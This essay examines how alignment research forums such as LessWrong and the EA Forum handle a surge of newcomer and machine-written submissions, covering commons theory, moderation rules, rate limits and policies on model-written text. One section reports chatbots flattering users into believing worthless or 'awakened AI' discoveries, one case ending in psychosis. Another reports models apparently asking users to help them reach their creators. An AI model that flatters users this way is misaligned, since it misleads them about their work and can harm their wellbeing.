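# Keeping Alignment Research Discussion Rigorous Amid Newcomers and Machine-Written Submissions

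## What a research commons is and why fast growth strains it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It draws on machine learning, mathematics and philosophy. Some of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist yet, so researchers often have to argue a point long before anyone can test it. They do much of this in public, on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI; its smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum; and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They also argue in papers on arXiv, where scientists post work before peer review, and at machine-learning conferences and their workshops.

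Journals play a small part in alignment research, partly by choice. When the Alignment Forum launched in October 2018, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that an online hub now seemed the better choice (quoted in the EA Forum's wiki by Pablo, 2022). Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), who are setting up a journal for the field, write in *An Alignment Journal* that existing journals are slow, expensive, conservative and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. They add that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and that their reviewers are rushed. A forum post goes up at once and anyone can answer it, though Riedel and colleagues note that deep expert review online often goes only to the most popular work. Their journal was still taking papers by invitation in late summer 2026,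 with general submissions planned for October, according to *The Alignment Journal*, the post that introduced its editors.

Since 2023 these places have received far more submissions from newcomers, people who have not yet had a contribution accepted in that community. Language models (AI systems that produce text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini) now write many of the submissions. A workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, received 143 papers in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its chairs think the field's natural growth and papers becoming easier to write both contributed, and they do not try to separate the two (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI generated content*).

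### What runs out

*Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) defines a commons as a resource that a group of people share and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which each person does what suits them and the group ends up worse off. A research commons is an openly accessible body of research discussion that its users write, read and maintain. LessWrong is one example, and Wikipedia is similar.

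The standard examples of a commons are fisheries and pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and one person's use leaves less for the next. Economists call the second property subtractability, and a good with both properties a common-pool resource. Knowledge mostly lacks subtractability, so it is not obvious what the dilemma could be in a research commons. Hess and Ostrom point out that the more people share useful knowledge, the better for everyone. Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* goes further and concludes that the classic tragedy, in which overuse destroys the resource, cannot happen to knowledge.

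Pollock is right about the texts, since a thousand people can read a post without diminishing it. But reading takes time, and as Herbert Simon wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". When a moderator spends an hour on a confused submission, that hour is no longer available for a sound one further down the queue. Attention is therefore subtractable, and anyone can draw on other people's attention by posting to an open forum, so it fits the definition of a common-pool resource rather well.

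Poor submissions can take the most effort to read. The interpretability workshop's chairs, who are specialists in the subject, report that they often read the same abstract three times without working out what it claimed. For careful reviews, Riedel and colleagues expect to pay reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per review, and they consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable.

Pollock also argues in the essay that the problem with a knowledge commons is production. Individuals do the work but everyone shares the result, so people leave the work to others. This applies directly to forums, where moderating and reviewing are work of this kind. MacKinlay and Riedel, in their first announcement of the alignment journal, call peer review a public good that is undersupplied because individual reviewers have little reason to provide it. Hess and Ostrom (2003) explain in *Ideas, Artifacts,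 and Facilities* why writing rules does not solve the problem. Everyone in a community benefits from good rules whether or not they helped write them, so making the rules is a second dilemma, and enforcing them is a third.

### Ostrom's principles, moved to a forum

For a long time most theorists thought that groups could not escape such dilemmas on their own. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herdsmen who share a pasture will ruin it, and saw only two remedies, private ownership and government control. But Hardin's pasture was "open to all", and the herdsmen hardly talked to one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries under rules their users had made. She first looked for specific rules that the successful systems shared and found none. She did find more general regularities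 that separated them from the failures, which she published as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and restated in a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009).

| Principle | In a fishery or irrigation system | On a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may harvest it | The site states which subjects belong and who may post |
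| Benefits in proportion to costs | What users may take depends on the labour, materials or money they put in | People who want readers also read and review others |
| Collective choice | Most people under the rules can help to change them | Members can debate and amend the posting rules |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to users | Moderators come from the membership or answer to it |
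| Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little, a serious or repeated one more | A note comes first, then a limit on posting, then a ban |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes locally, fast and cheaply | An author can contest a rejection without a campaign |
| Right to organise | Outside authorities let users make their own rules | The site's owner lets the community govern itself |
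| Nested enterprises | Small units run their own affairs inside larger ones | Topic areas have their own moderators under site-wide rules |

The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom because economists who study crime stress penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from an offence, yet in many of these systems the first fine was too small to do that. Ostrom's explanation is that the fine works as information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and that the others will keep trusting them if it does not happen again. Everyone else learns that rule-breakers get caught, which matters to people who are willing to cooperate only as long as others do too.

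Michael Cox coded 33 later studies that had evaluated Ostrom's principles. By Ostrom's account, 73% were moderately or highly supportive, and one was strongly negative. Those studies were about forests, pastures, water and fish. Safner has applied the principles to Wikipedia, and Bollier's *Applying Ostrom's Guidelines to the Design of Software Platforms* describes three computer scientists' attempt to state them formally for electronic systems that share out resources. But Hess and Ostrom warned in 2007 that the principles came from small, homogeneous systems, and left open whether they fit anything as large and mixed as a knowledge commons.

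The caution is justified because a fisher only takes from the shared stock, whereas a contributor to a forum takes readers' time but may also add useful knowledge. Turning a stranger away from a fishing village leaves more fish for the villagers, but turning one away from a forum can deprive its members of a sound criticism. The members who exclude the stranger are unlikely to notice this loss because they never hear the criticism.

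It is also hard to tell who the outsiders are. Ostrom's chapter cites a proposal by Morrow and Hull to extend the first principle so that users must be able to *defend* the resource from outsiders as well as identify them. A village can do this because people recognise one another. Online, readers can learn very little from an account name about the person behind it, or about whether that person wrote the text. Entry is also easier, because a stranger needs a boat to overfish but only an email address to post. This weakens graduated sanctions in particular, because a mild first penalty works on people who have to go on living among those who caught them, and someone who can open a new account at will can return each time as a first offender.

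### Filtering as classification

A forum cannot easily get more attention from its readers, so it has to choose which submissions receive it. One way is gatekeeping, which means deciding before publication who or what may appear. A gatekeeper reads a submission and lets it through if its quality seems to clear some bar. Because this impression is noisy, the gatekeeper sometimes accepts submissions that are not worth readers' time (false acceptances) and rejects some that are (false rejections). Raising the bar reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so gatekeepers can reduce both only by judging quality more accurately.

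Suppose a forum receives 100 submissions, of which 10 are good, and its skilled moderators accept 90% of the good ones and only 10% of the bad. They accept 9 good submissions and 9 bad ones, so half of what readers see is worth reading. If the bad submissions then grow from 90 to 900, while the good ones stay at 10 and the moderators stay just as skilled, they accept 9 good submissions and 90 bad ones, and the share worth reading falls to one in eleven.

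The moderators can raise the bar, and what this costs depends on how the scores spread out. Assume that the scores of good and of bad submissions both follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. Acceptance rates of 90% and 10% then put the average good submission 2.56 standard deviations above the average bad one, with the bar halfway between, at 1.28. For half of what appears to be good again, the 10 good submissions must yield as many acceptances as the 900 bad ones, so the acceptance rate for good work must be 90 times the rate for bad. With Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, the new bar *t* has to satisfy

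1 − Φ(*t* − 2.56) = 90 × [1 − Φ(*t*)],

which gives *t* ≈ 2.53. The moderators now accept about 0.57% of the bad submissions and only 51% of the good. The bar has climbed almost to the level of the average good submission, so nearly half of the good work falls below it. Nothing about that work has changed. It is the company it arrives in that has cost it its place, and LessWrong's moderators have reasoned in a similar way about their own bar.

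Reading more carefully can keep the good share at half without losing good submissions. If the spread in scores comes entirely from readers' errors, and two readers err independently, averaging their scores improves discernment just enough to restore the earlier result of 9 good and 9 bad submissions.

| Situation | Good accepted, of 10 | Bad accepted | Good share of what appears | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
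| 90 bad, original bar | 9 | 9 | 50% | 100 |
| 900 bad, original bar | 9 | 90 | 9% | 910 |
| 900 bad, higher bar | about 5 | about 5 | 50% | 910 |
| 900 bad, two readers each | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1,820 |

The drawback, shown in the last column, is the amount of reading. To publish the same nine good posts, the careful option takes eighteen times as many readings as the forum needed before submissions surged. Even the option that discards half of the good work takes nine times as many.

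The example probably overstates how accurately moderators can judge submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models peer review under a flood of papers, and in that model one full review correlates only about 0.54 with a paper's quality. If quality and scores are both normally distributed, a moderator with that accuracy who accepts 18 of 100 submissions catches only about half of the best ten, whereas the example assumed nine. The normal distribution is also a simplifying assumption. After the flood, the results depend on the rare bad submissions that look excellent, and if these are more common than a normal distribution implies, moderators have to raise the bar for acceptance even further.

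### What language models change

Growth alone would cause these problems, but language models make them worse, most obviously because they have made papers much easier to write but not to check. Arditi and colleagues describe how anyone can now give an agent a research prompt and get back something that roughly resembles a conference paper in form. An expert still has to spend time finding out whether it is any good. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but much alignment research consists of conceptual arguments and loosely specified experiments that no program can settle in that way. Specialised AI review services exist, and Riedel and colleagues put the cost of one of the better-known ones at $30 to $50 a paper, but they intend to pay human reviewers as well.

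Language models also make it harder for moderators to reject weak submissions at a glance. This used to work for some submissions, because an author who had not thought very hard usually had not written very well either. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how much effort workers put into written proposals to employers on an online labour platform. Before language models, proposals that took more effort tended to be stronger. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more effort tended to be weaker, though at every level of effort these proposals were stronger on average than the old ones had been. An employer who took a strong proposal as a sign of effort would have been misled. Job applications are not research posts, but a moderator who skims relies on the same inference. In the worked example, losing such a cue makes good and bad submissions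 look more alike. If the gap between them narrows from 2.56 to 2 standard deviations, the moderators can keep the half share only by rejecting about 80% of the good submissions.

Some of the added submissions are work that people would once have kept to themselves. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model authors who have some idea of how good their work is and submit only when the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the reward, is high enough to make submitting worthwhile. Authors thus do part of the filtering before any reviewer sees the paper. In the model, less accurate review brings in more submissions because weaker papers have a better chance of acceptance. More submissions in turn make review less accurate, since editors have to overwork their best reviewers or call on worse ones. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this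 loop continues until every author submits everything. Their model also concerns a selective journal with a fixed number of places, and although a forum has no such limit, its readers' time is still fixed.

In this model, a high bar discourages weak submissions only if submitting takes effort. In the worked example, a bad submission has about one chance in 175 of getting through after the moderators raise the bar. An author who needs a weekend to write a post and suspects that it is weak will hardly bother at those odds. But if a post takes only ten minutes and a prompt, it can still be worth submitting, as long as publication is worth more to the author than 175 times those ten minutes.

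More writing is not bad in itself. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models the effort of polishing a paper separately from the effort of carrying out the research. In the model, easier polishing lowers net scientific output, while easier execution raises it, up to a limit set by the effort needed to produce and interpret an original idea. Easier polishing can also do less harm if researchers put the time it saves into substance, but the early evidence from journals is not encouraging. Submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the quality of the writing has declined. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the journal's AI task force attributes nearly all of both trends to AI-generated text.

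## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum admit newcomers

Before 2023, LessWrong's moderators approved nearly everything from new users that was earnest or passably written. They often approved posts they thought were bad and then downvoted them. This was manageable because few newcomers came, and many of those had found the site through related blogs or machine-learning research and already shared some of its habits.

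LessWrong's traffic doubled in the year to spring 2023, as AI became front-page news. A burst of new accounts followed an article in *TIME* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, called for a shutdown of AI development. On 4 April a moderator who posts as Raemon announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). Raemon wrote that the new users seemed to have come to discuss AI and cared less about the site's standards of argument. Members expect one another to treat beliefs as probabilities, to say what would change their minds, and to know the main ideas of the Sequences, a collection of Yudkowsky's essays with over half a million words. Posts about moderation also became more common. The site's index of them, *LW Moderation*, lists none from 2022 and nine from April to June 2023.

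### Setting the bar

Later that April Ruby, the lead moderator, sketched a scale of what people might submit.

| Level | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|
| 7 | Work by the very top researchers |
| 6 | Work by aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Seems new and interesting |
| 4 | Goes beyond introductory questions |
| 3 | Does not seem badly wrong or confused |
| 2 | Well enough written, or at least earnest |
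| 1 | Written by a human |
| 0 | Spam |

The bar had been at level 2. Ruby thought anything from 3 to 5 was a plausible replacement, and expected the team to work somewhere between 2.5 and 4 for the time being. The right level depended on how many people were arriving. A site with few newcomers can absorb some bad posts, but a site with ten times as many newcomers may have to reject some good posts to avoid being overwhelmed, as in the worked example in the previous section. Ruby also suspected that the newcomers were weaker on average than earlier ones, because when LessWrong was obscure, the people who heard of it tended to be those who would fit in.

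One reader objected to level 4, pointing out that asking about the basics, not knowing them and criticising them are different things, and that informed criticism of the basics is very valuable. Ruby strongly agreed. In practice, moderators may find it hard to tell these apart, because a beginner and a serious critic can both open by denying something that most members consider settled. Ruby posted a draft of the moderators' reply to rejected authors under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, advising critics to attack the reasons for a common view as well as the view itself. This is good advice, though it means outside critics must learn the site's arguments before their own will be heard.

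Ruby also considered where the filtering should happen. If everything goes live and users vote, no small group decides what people may read, but several people will have wasted time on a bad post by the time it sinks to −20. If moderators read submissions first, readers see less bad work but depend on a few people's judgement, and a comment may appear only after the conversation has ended. A site can also have two sections with different standards. LessWrong once tried this with sections named Main and Discussion, and Ruby believed that users had developed bad habits in choosing between them. The team decided to have moderators review a newcomer's first submissions and to rely on votes for most later ones.

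### What happens to a first post

In 2023, newcomers who started a post saw a notice that compared a first post to a university application and warned of a particularly high standard for writing about AI. First posts went to the moderators, as they still do in 2026. Software now screens them too, and automatically rejects those that score above a threshold for machine-written content, according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). The moderators also write there that their quality bar for new users has not changed.

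When moderators reject a post, they can tick one or more stock reasons, each of which sends the author a longer explanation, and can add a personal note. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) lists reasons including low-quality or introductory writing about AI, failure to address earlier discussion, missing basics of reasoning, muddled argument, an unclear introduction, blog cross-posts that do not suit the site, and gratuitous offence.

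Some of these reasons concern how quickly a moderator can assess a text more than how good it is. Raemon discouraged fiction and long manifestos as first posts because both take a lot of work to evaluate, although established users may publish either. In a more recent rejection message, the moderators recommend something short that makes the author's strongest argument, and acknowledge that academics usually write differently. They explain that they get many AI essays every day and cannot review them all thoroughly. This saves the moderators time, but the people most often rejected by mistake are probably those whose ideas take a long time to explain and academics who write the way their field taught them.

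Since May 2023 the moderators have published a list of what they reject, usually with a reason. Ruby explains in *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023) that the list omits the author's username, which spares people some embarrassment. The list lets the moderators reject more while doing so openly. Readers who disagree with a decision can message the team, raise it in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about it. The moderators also argued in *[New] Rejected Content Section* that newcomers should now be less afraid to post, since a private rejection hurts less than public downvotes.

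By Ostrom's principles, the list is a good way to monitor the moderators, but the system is weaker at settling disputes. In the draft reply, the moderators told rejected authors that they read most messages but might not answer, and could not have a long exchange.

For a while Ruby leaned towards refusing introductory AI questions, but did not like turning away people who wanted to learn. The team instead sent them to open threads for basic questions, where the standard is lower than for posts. Ruby thought an existing question-and-answer site could not replace these threads because it called for one-sentence questions and tried to match them to questions it already had. For someone who had written a weak post about AI and wanted to try again, Raemon suggested about 16 hours of reading, four hours of thinking about one unanswered sub-question, and then a new post. Raemon was content to lose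 people with confused ideas who would not put in those 20 hours. Recent rejection messages also direct authors to a page of introductory material.

After first approving a newcomer, moderators tend to watch their next few contributions before approving the account more fully. The site also flags a user for another review if their karma turns negative or they post several downvoted items in a row. Sanctions include, in order of severity, warnings, limits on how often someone may post, temporary bans and permanent bans. Ruby thought moderators had done too little in the past because even a temporary ban felt like a big step, so the limits gave them a milder option.

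### Karma and rate limits

Users vote posts and comments up or down, and a user's karma is the sum of the votes on their contributions. They can also cast strong votes. The more upvotes a user has received, the more their own votes count, so established members have more influence over which contributions rank highly. On comments, a separate vote records agreement or disagreement and does not affect karma. Readers can therefore upvote a good argument for a conclusion they reject, although one user complained that people who disagree with a comment tend to downvote it as well.

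In June 2023 LessWrong began using karma to limit how often people can post. Raemon describes the rules in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023). They combine a user's total karma with "recent karma", the net score of the last 20 posts and comments without the user's own votes. The main thresholds, as of January 2025, were these:

| Trigger | Comments allowed | Posts allowed |
|---|---|---|
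| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Total karma below 0 | 1 a day | 1 in two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower | 3 a day | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 in three days | 1 a week |
| Recent karma −30 or lower, at least 5 downvoters | 1 a week | 1 in two weeks |

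The weekly limit on comments counts only the past month, so a user can get out of it. Raemon later restricted the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, because the downvote data were not good enough to avoid limiting the wrong people. The three-a-day rule for low recent karma was still limiting users about a year after that January 2025 summary. The EA Forum has adopted the same system.

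Under that rule, a newcomer whose last 20 comments received no votes can post only three a day. Raemon reasoned that every comment takes up some of readers' attention, equivalent to perhaps a fifth of a karma point. By that estimate, 20 comments need to earn four points to be worth the attention they take, but the rule requires only two. Votes also depend on how many people are reading, so a newcomer who answers technical questions in a quiet thread may earn no karma for useful work. Raemon exempted users with 2,000 karma or more partly because they are more likely to be having a long exchange on an obscure topic.

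The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, but it did not work as intended. Anyone who writes a lot collects a few downvoters, even when most readers like their work. Once they have enough, a single strong downvote from an opponent can trigger the rate limit. An established user reported being limited this way in a comment on *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, and Raemon agreed that the system probably should not have limited that user. The user had also noticed that people could escape a limit by writing comments too bland to attract votes until the downvoted ones were no longer among their last 20. Raemon had seen this loophole too and was waiting to see whether anyone exploited it.

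Users under a limit often suspect that readers are punishing them for disagreeing. Raemon accepts that this sometimes happens but thinks good dissent does well on LessWrong, and cites two critical posts that ranked among the site's most upvoted. But Raemon also observes in the same reply that readers usually give a few upvotes to weak comments that agree with the prevailing view and a few downvotes to weak comments that disagree. Two newcomers of equally modest ability could therefore have quite different first months, depending on which side they took.

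### The Alignment Forum as an inner tier

The Alignment Forum is close to the two-section arrangement that Ruby had been wary of. It shares a database with LessWrong, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. In August 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, according to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), which still serves as its guide. Members can post without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. The Forum has its own karma.

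Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post to the Forum, or submit it to the Forum directly. The administrators promise to decide on direct submissions within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. Meanwhile, the post appears on LessWrong. They wrote that promise before LessWrong began holding back weak first posts, so someone new to both sites presumably now has to pass both checks. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. The aim is for researchers to be able to trust that everything on the Forum is worth reading, even if some rejections are mistaken.

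In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student in interpretability described trying to join the forum. The student applied three times over many months, never got a direct reply, and heard news only through a co-author, Owen Shen, a member who knew one of the moderators. The two had written a long review of interpretability research, and Shen had to publish it and answer the comments because the student's account could not do either. After the review came out, a moderator declined to make the student a member and mentioned that nobody was in charge of memberships. The student objected that access seemed to depend on personal connections, and that researchers elsewhere would find it odd to have to go through a forum about rationality to discuss AI safety.

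A moderator replied that the student's inability to reply to comments was a bug. The moderator also conceded that the application form gave the wrong impression, because the team used it to inform occasional rounds of invitations and did not answer each application. But the moderator defended the high bar for membership on the grounds that members choose what appears on the Forum, which makes them more like a journal's editors than its authors. The moderator added that almost all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they would not take part in an open forum. Trial memberships, the moderator argued, would take a lot of moderation and leave people angry when they lost access, and giving feedback on every submission would take an estimated two or three full-time staff.

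They disagreed partly because they meant different things by "closed". The moderator considered the Forum open because anyone could post on LessWrong, where Forum members would see the work and might promote it. The student wanted to know what an outsider had to do to take part directly, and found it easier to get a paper into an AI conference. The moderator was right that most academic venues offer outsiders no public comment section. But the student mainly objected to not being able to predict the outcome, and the moderator could offer only an informal remedy, which was to message the team and get an answer about a particular post within 24 hours.

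In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, a new member asks why they were approved. A moderator replies that they had gone through a pile of old applications before a blogging event and approved three or four people. The usual routes were to write comments that members promoted, to have a name the moderator recognised from good alignment work, or to attend the right event. An outsider without contacts or a reputation can use only the first route.

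The moderator who answered the student also said that the team had considered the case and thought the student fell short. The moderator added that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability and might later feel silly about the decision. Interpretability has since become a large part of the field, judging by the 801 papers submitted to its 2026 workshop. One case can't show how often the Forum gets such decisions wrong, but it illustrates how a mistake can happen. Moderators judge best in the areas they know, so they are most likely to miss good work in a branch of the field that is new to them.

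### How many good submissions get lost

Rejected newcomers complain that they cannot tell what the moderators want. In August 2023 one described submitting a proposal for measuring alignment. The author was told it was too simple and then, after adding detail, that it was too complex. A moderator then explained that they had a policy of not reading it closely enough to decide, and that no version of it would be accepted as a first post. The author tried the open thread instead and, by their own account, was banned. When the author raised the matter on the EA Forum, a reader there found the rejected text scattered and very hard to follow, and the author accepted the criticism. The moderators may well have been right about the post, but their explanation, though honest, gave the author little help in improving it.

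It is harder to tell how much the process discourages people. One new user wrote to Ruby that they would have much preferred a clear rejection to the downvotes their first posts received. That supports the moderators' case, but it comes from someone who stayed. Raemon worried that the warning about first posts would most deter conscientious people, who might be the ones with good posts to offer. A week after the warning went up, submissions had not obviously fallen, but who was submitting could still have changed. Later sections describe experiments that test such effects properly.

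In a comment on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a user called Portia, who worked in academia, argued that a high bar reduces diversity by putting off the many newcomers who don't know LessWrong's canon but do know other relevant things. Portia also found it funny that a community that resents academics for ignoring people without credentials would set up its own barrier. The reply was that everything depends on the ratio of newcomers to existing members, because a community can explain itself to newcomers only when it is large compared with their number.

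The public list of rejections should help settle these complaints. One user who read it soon after the launch came away with more respect for the moderators. The list included an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Yudkowsky and a post by someone who heard voices at night. It also had a lot of fiction and many introductory questions, which the user thought would have been fine once a month but not every day. In 2026, a newcomer who signed *A letter to the editor* as Richard went through the list and was surprised by how many rejections cited suspected machine-written text. Richard feared that careful, well-structured writers would be rejected by mistake, but gave no example of this happening.

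Ruby had hoped that people would look at the list of rejected material and feel that keeping it off the site was overwhelmingly good. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because when most submissions are bad, the list can look almost entirely bad even if the moderators are rejecting a substantial share of the good ones. In the spring of 2023 they were rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from newish users met the bar. If one rejection in twenty was a mistake, the list would be 95% bad, but 13 or 14 of the roughly 270 comments rejected each month would be good. The moderators would be accepting 60 to 90 a month, so even if all of those were good, they would be turning away between 13% and 18% of the good comments.

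Readers of the list also see the moderator's reason next to each text, which probably makes them more likely to agree with it. A fairer check would have experienced members grade an unlabeled mix of rejected and accepted submissions. The moderators do not seem to have published such a check, or figures on how many rejections they reverse and how many rejected authors later write something good. The list also cannot include people who read the warnings and never submitted anything.

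One user proposed testing the rate limits on past data by applying them to the early comments of people who had joined in the previous three or four years and become good contributors. If this would have blocked more than a handful of them, the user argued, LessWrong should not adopt the limits. Raemon did compare the thresholds with current users' karma, and drew on the team's experience of reading about 20 contributions a day from fairly new users. Neither shows how the limits would have affected today's good contributors in their first weeks.

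## Rules for machine-written posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum

In July 2025 Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were coming to LessWrong with much the same story. They said they had discovered some "emergent" or "recursive" process while talking to a chatbot, and they wanted to present the conversation as a case study. The posts mostly looked machine-written, and the evidence usually came from a model that the user had prompted into playing an AI on the verge of waking up. A table kept by another moderator showed an average of about eight posts a day for the previous month, plus about 80 comments in total. That is nearly 11 posts and comments a day, at the low end of Raemon's range, compared with an average that had once been below one.

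Chatbots were sending people to LessWrong. A reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots, mostly without logging in, where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong. ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. LessWrong was probably getting far more than its share of these posts, so its figures are weak evidence of how common these experiences were elsewhere.

About eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more research that looked plausible at a glance. Typically, the author had a degree in another field and had spent months working with ChatGPT to run experiments on a neural network's internals. The author used terms from interpretability but seldom explained why the experiment should show anything interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of these posts was real.

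### How a flattering model convinces its user

Raemon had asked for something to send to these people, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* appeared within days. It first explains how developers make a chatbot. A language model learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to pick up small clues about who is writing and what they want. Developers then train it to keep to one character and to give replies that people rate highly. They can reward correct answers when a question has a checkable one, but for vaguer questions, such as whether an idea is profound, they mostly reward whatever people like. The model becomes very good at predicting what a particular user hopes to hear, and tends to say it.

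One person quoted in the post had started from the premise that a chatbot was conscious, asked it leading questions and received leading answers. Within weeks they had a psychotic episode, despite having no history of mental illness. Few people who send research to LessWrong are in that position, but the same thing can happen to them in a milder form. Someone who writes like a serious researcher with a hard problem gets replies like those of a great scientist's assistant in a film. By the post's estimate, models describe anything better than a three out of ten as good. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't help, because the model then condemns everything, and its verdict still doesn't depend on the quality of the idea.

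This also makes moderators' work harder. A paper written with such a model reads much the same whether its idea is valuable or worthless, so readers who have seen dozens of worthless ones stop reading as soon as they recognise the style. The post therefore advises authors to write without a model, start with a version a few sentences long, and try it on other people. It warns that explaining how carefully they used a model will not help, since many bad papers carry the same disclaimer.

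The post describes its explanation of the flattery as a very good guess. Its evidence is mostly stories from Reddit and examples from one notoriously agreeable version of ChatGPT. The post also claims that models become unreliable as soon as an author attempts anything original. This described the models of mid-2025, but newer models have made it out of date.

In September 2025, the user eggsyntax wrote a companion piece, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, for people with a theory to publish. It lists warning signs: a conversation of more than eight turns, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, new terminology, words such as "fractal" and "coherence", and a model that treats the author's doubts as further proof of the theory. It recommends three checks for anyone who recognises several of these signs.

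1. Give a written account of the idea to a different leading model, with memory and personalisation switched off, and decide beforehand how much its answer will count. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct. It also mentions that some people have been fooled in this way, and never reveals that the work is the user's own.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish its predictions in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
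3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the results of the first two checks, and only then ask people for comments.

The first check is designed to remove the clues a model uses to work out what the user wants and flatter them. That is why it asks for a model's verdict even though the post called models' value judgements more or less fake. The check stops working if the author carries on the conversation. eggsyntax expects authors to be tempted to show a bad verdict to the model that helped them, which will then explain why the verdict is wrong.

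A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected to the second check, pointing out that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or no experiment, and that knowing the state of the art in a field is a better test of readiness. eggsyntax mostly agreed but kept the rule, fearing that people who had been fooled would seize on any exemption. The rule is a problem for alignment research, where an author with a conceptual argument often has nothing to measure. eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics and might reasonably have exempted conceptual arguments too, though readiness would then have to be judged mainly by Steiner's test. An addendum makes clear that a model's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

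### LessWrong's two policies

LessWrong adopted a policy on machine-written text on 24 March 2025, before the wave. It resembled a proposal by the writer Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, that people should be free to use models but must improve the text before posting it. Gwern argued that readers give a comment their time because they assume its author tried to make it worthwhile, so writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it.

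The moderators required anyone using a model as a writing assistant to spend at least one minute per 50 words, add significant value of their own, and vouch for everything in the post. Writers could not include information they had not verified or did not understand, and could not write in the typical style of an AI assistant. At that rate, a 2,000-word post would take at least 40 minutes to write, roughly five times as long as it takes to read.

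As exceptions to the rules, authors could quote a model in order to discuss what it had written, or put its text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. The quality of the text in that section did not matter as long as the post made sense without it. An AI agent could post if a person worked with it and vouched for the result. It could post alone only if it had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's prospects. In 2026 this last case began to seem more plausible. Raemon reported that two new users in one week said Claude had asked them to help it reach its creators. Raemon took this for role-play but thought that a model might one day really try, and that the shift from role-play to real attempts could be gradual.

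Moderators could see a post's style, but not how long its author had spent on it or whether the author had checked it. In practice, the ban on writing in an AI assistant's style became a ban on using models to write. The moderators later admitted that they enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. They also added a note barring first-time authors from including any model-generated text.

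The second policy, announced in March 2026 in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, replaced the time rule with a definition of "LLM output". The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. It excludes code, lightly edited text, and facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help and put into their own words. Authors may still use LLM output, but they must put it in a block that names the model or in a labelled collapsible section.

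The software that rejects newcomers' posts now also checks established users' posts, ignoring any text inside the blocks, and the moderators announced that they would lower its threshold. One moderator described the new policy as almost strictly more permissive than the old one. That is true of the written rules, but the policy is now stricter for established users whose machine-edited posts the moderators had previously let through.

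The blocks, set in a slightly different typeface with the model's name at the top, turned out to be hard to see. The announcement included one as a demonstration, and several readers thought the block ended after its first paragraph. One nearly complained that the moderators were breaking their own rule. Oliver Habryka, the administrator who had argued for this design, wanted readers to be able to find out where a passage came from without being constantly reminded of it. He said a conspicuous block would discourage authors from using it. Raemon would have made the blocks look like quotations, so that nobody skimming could mistake a model's text for the author's. Both concerns were reasonable, since readers can use a prominent label to skip the passage, which gives authors a reason not to apply one.

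### How the EA Forum moved from disclosure to automatic labels

The EA Forum's moderators first tried relying on authors' honesty. In spring 2026 they began to require a note at the top of any post that a model had largely written. *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026) explains why they chose disclosure, which lets readers decide for themselves, over two simpler options. A ban would hurt writers who find models very helpful for getting ideas across, and some readers don't mind the result. Relying on votes alone would waste readers' time, because many posts looked like good posts but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none.

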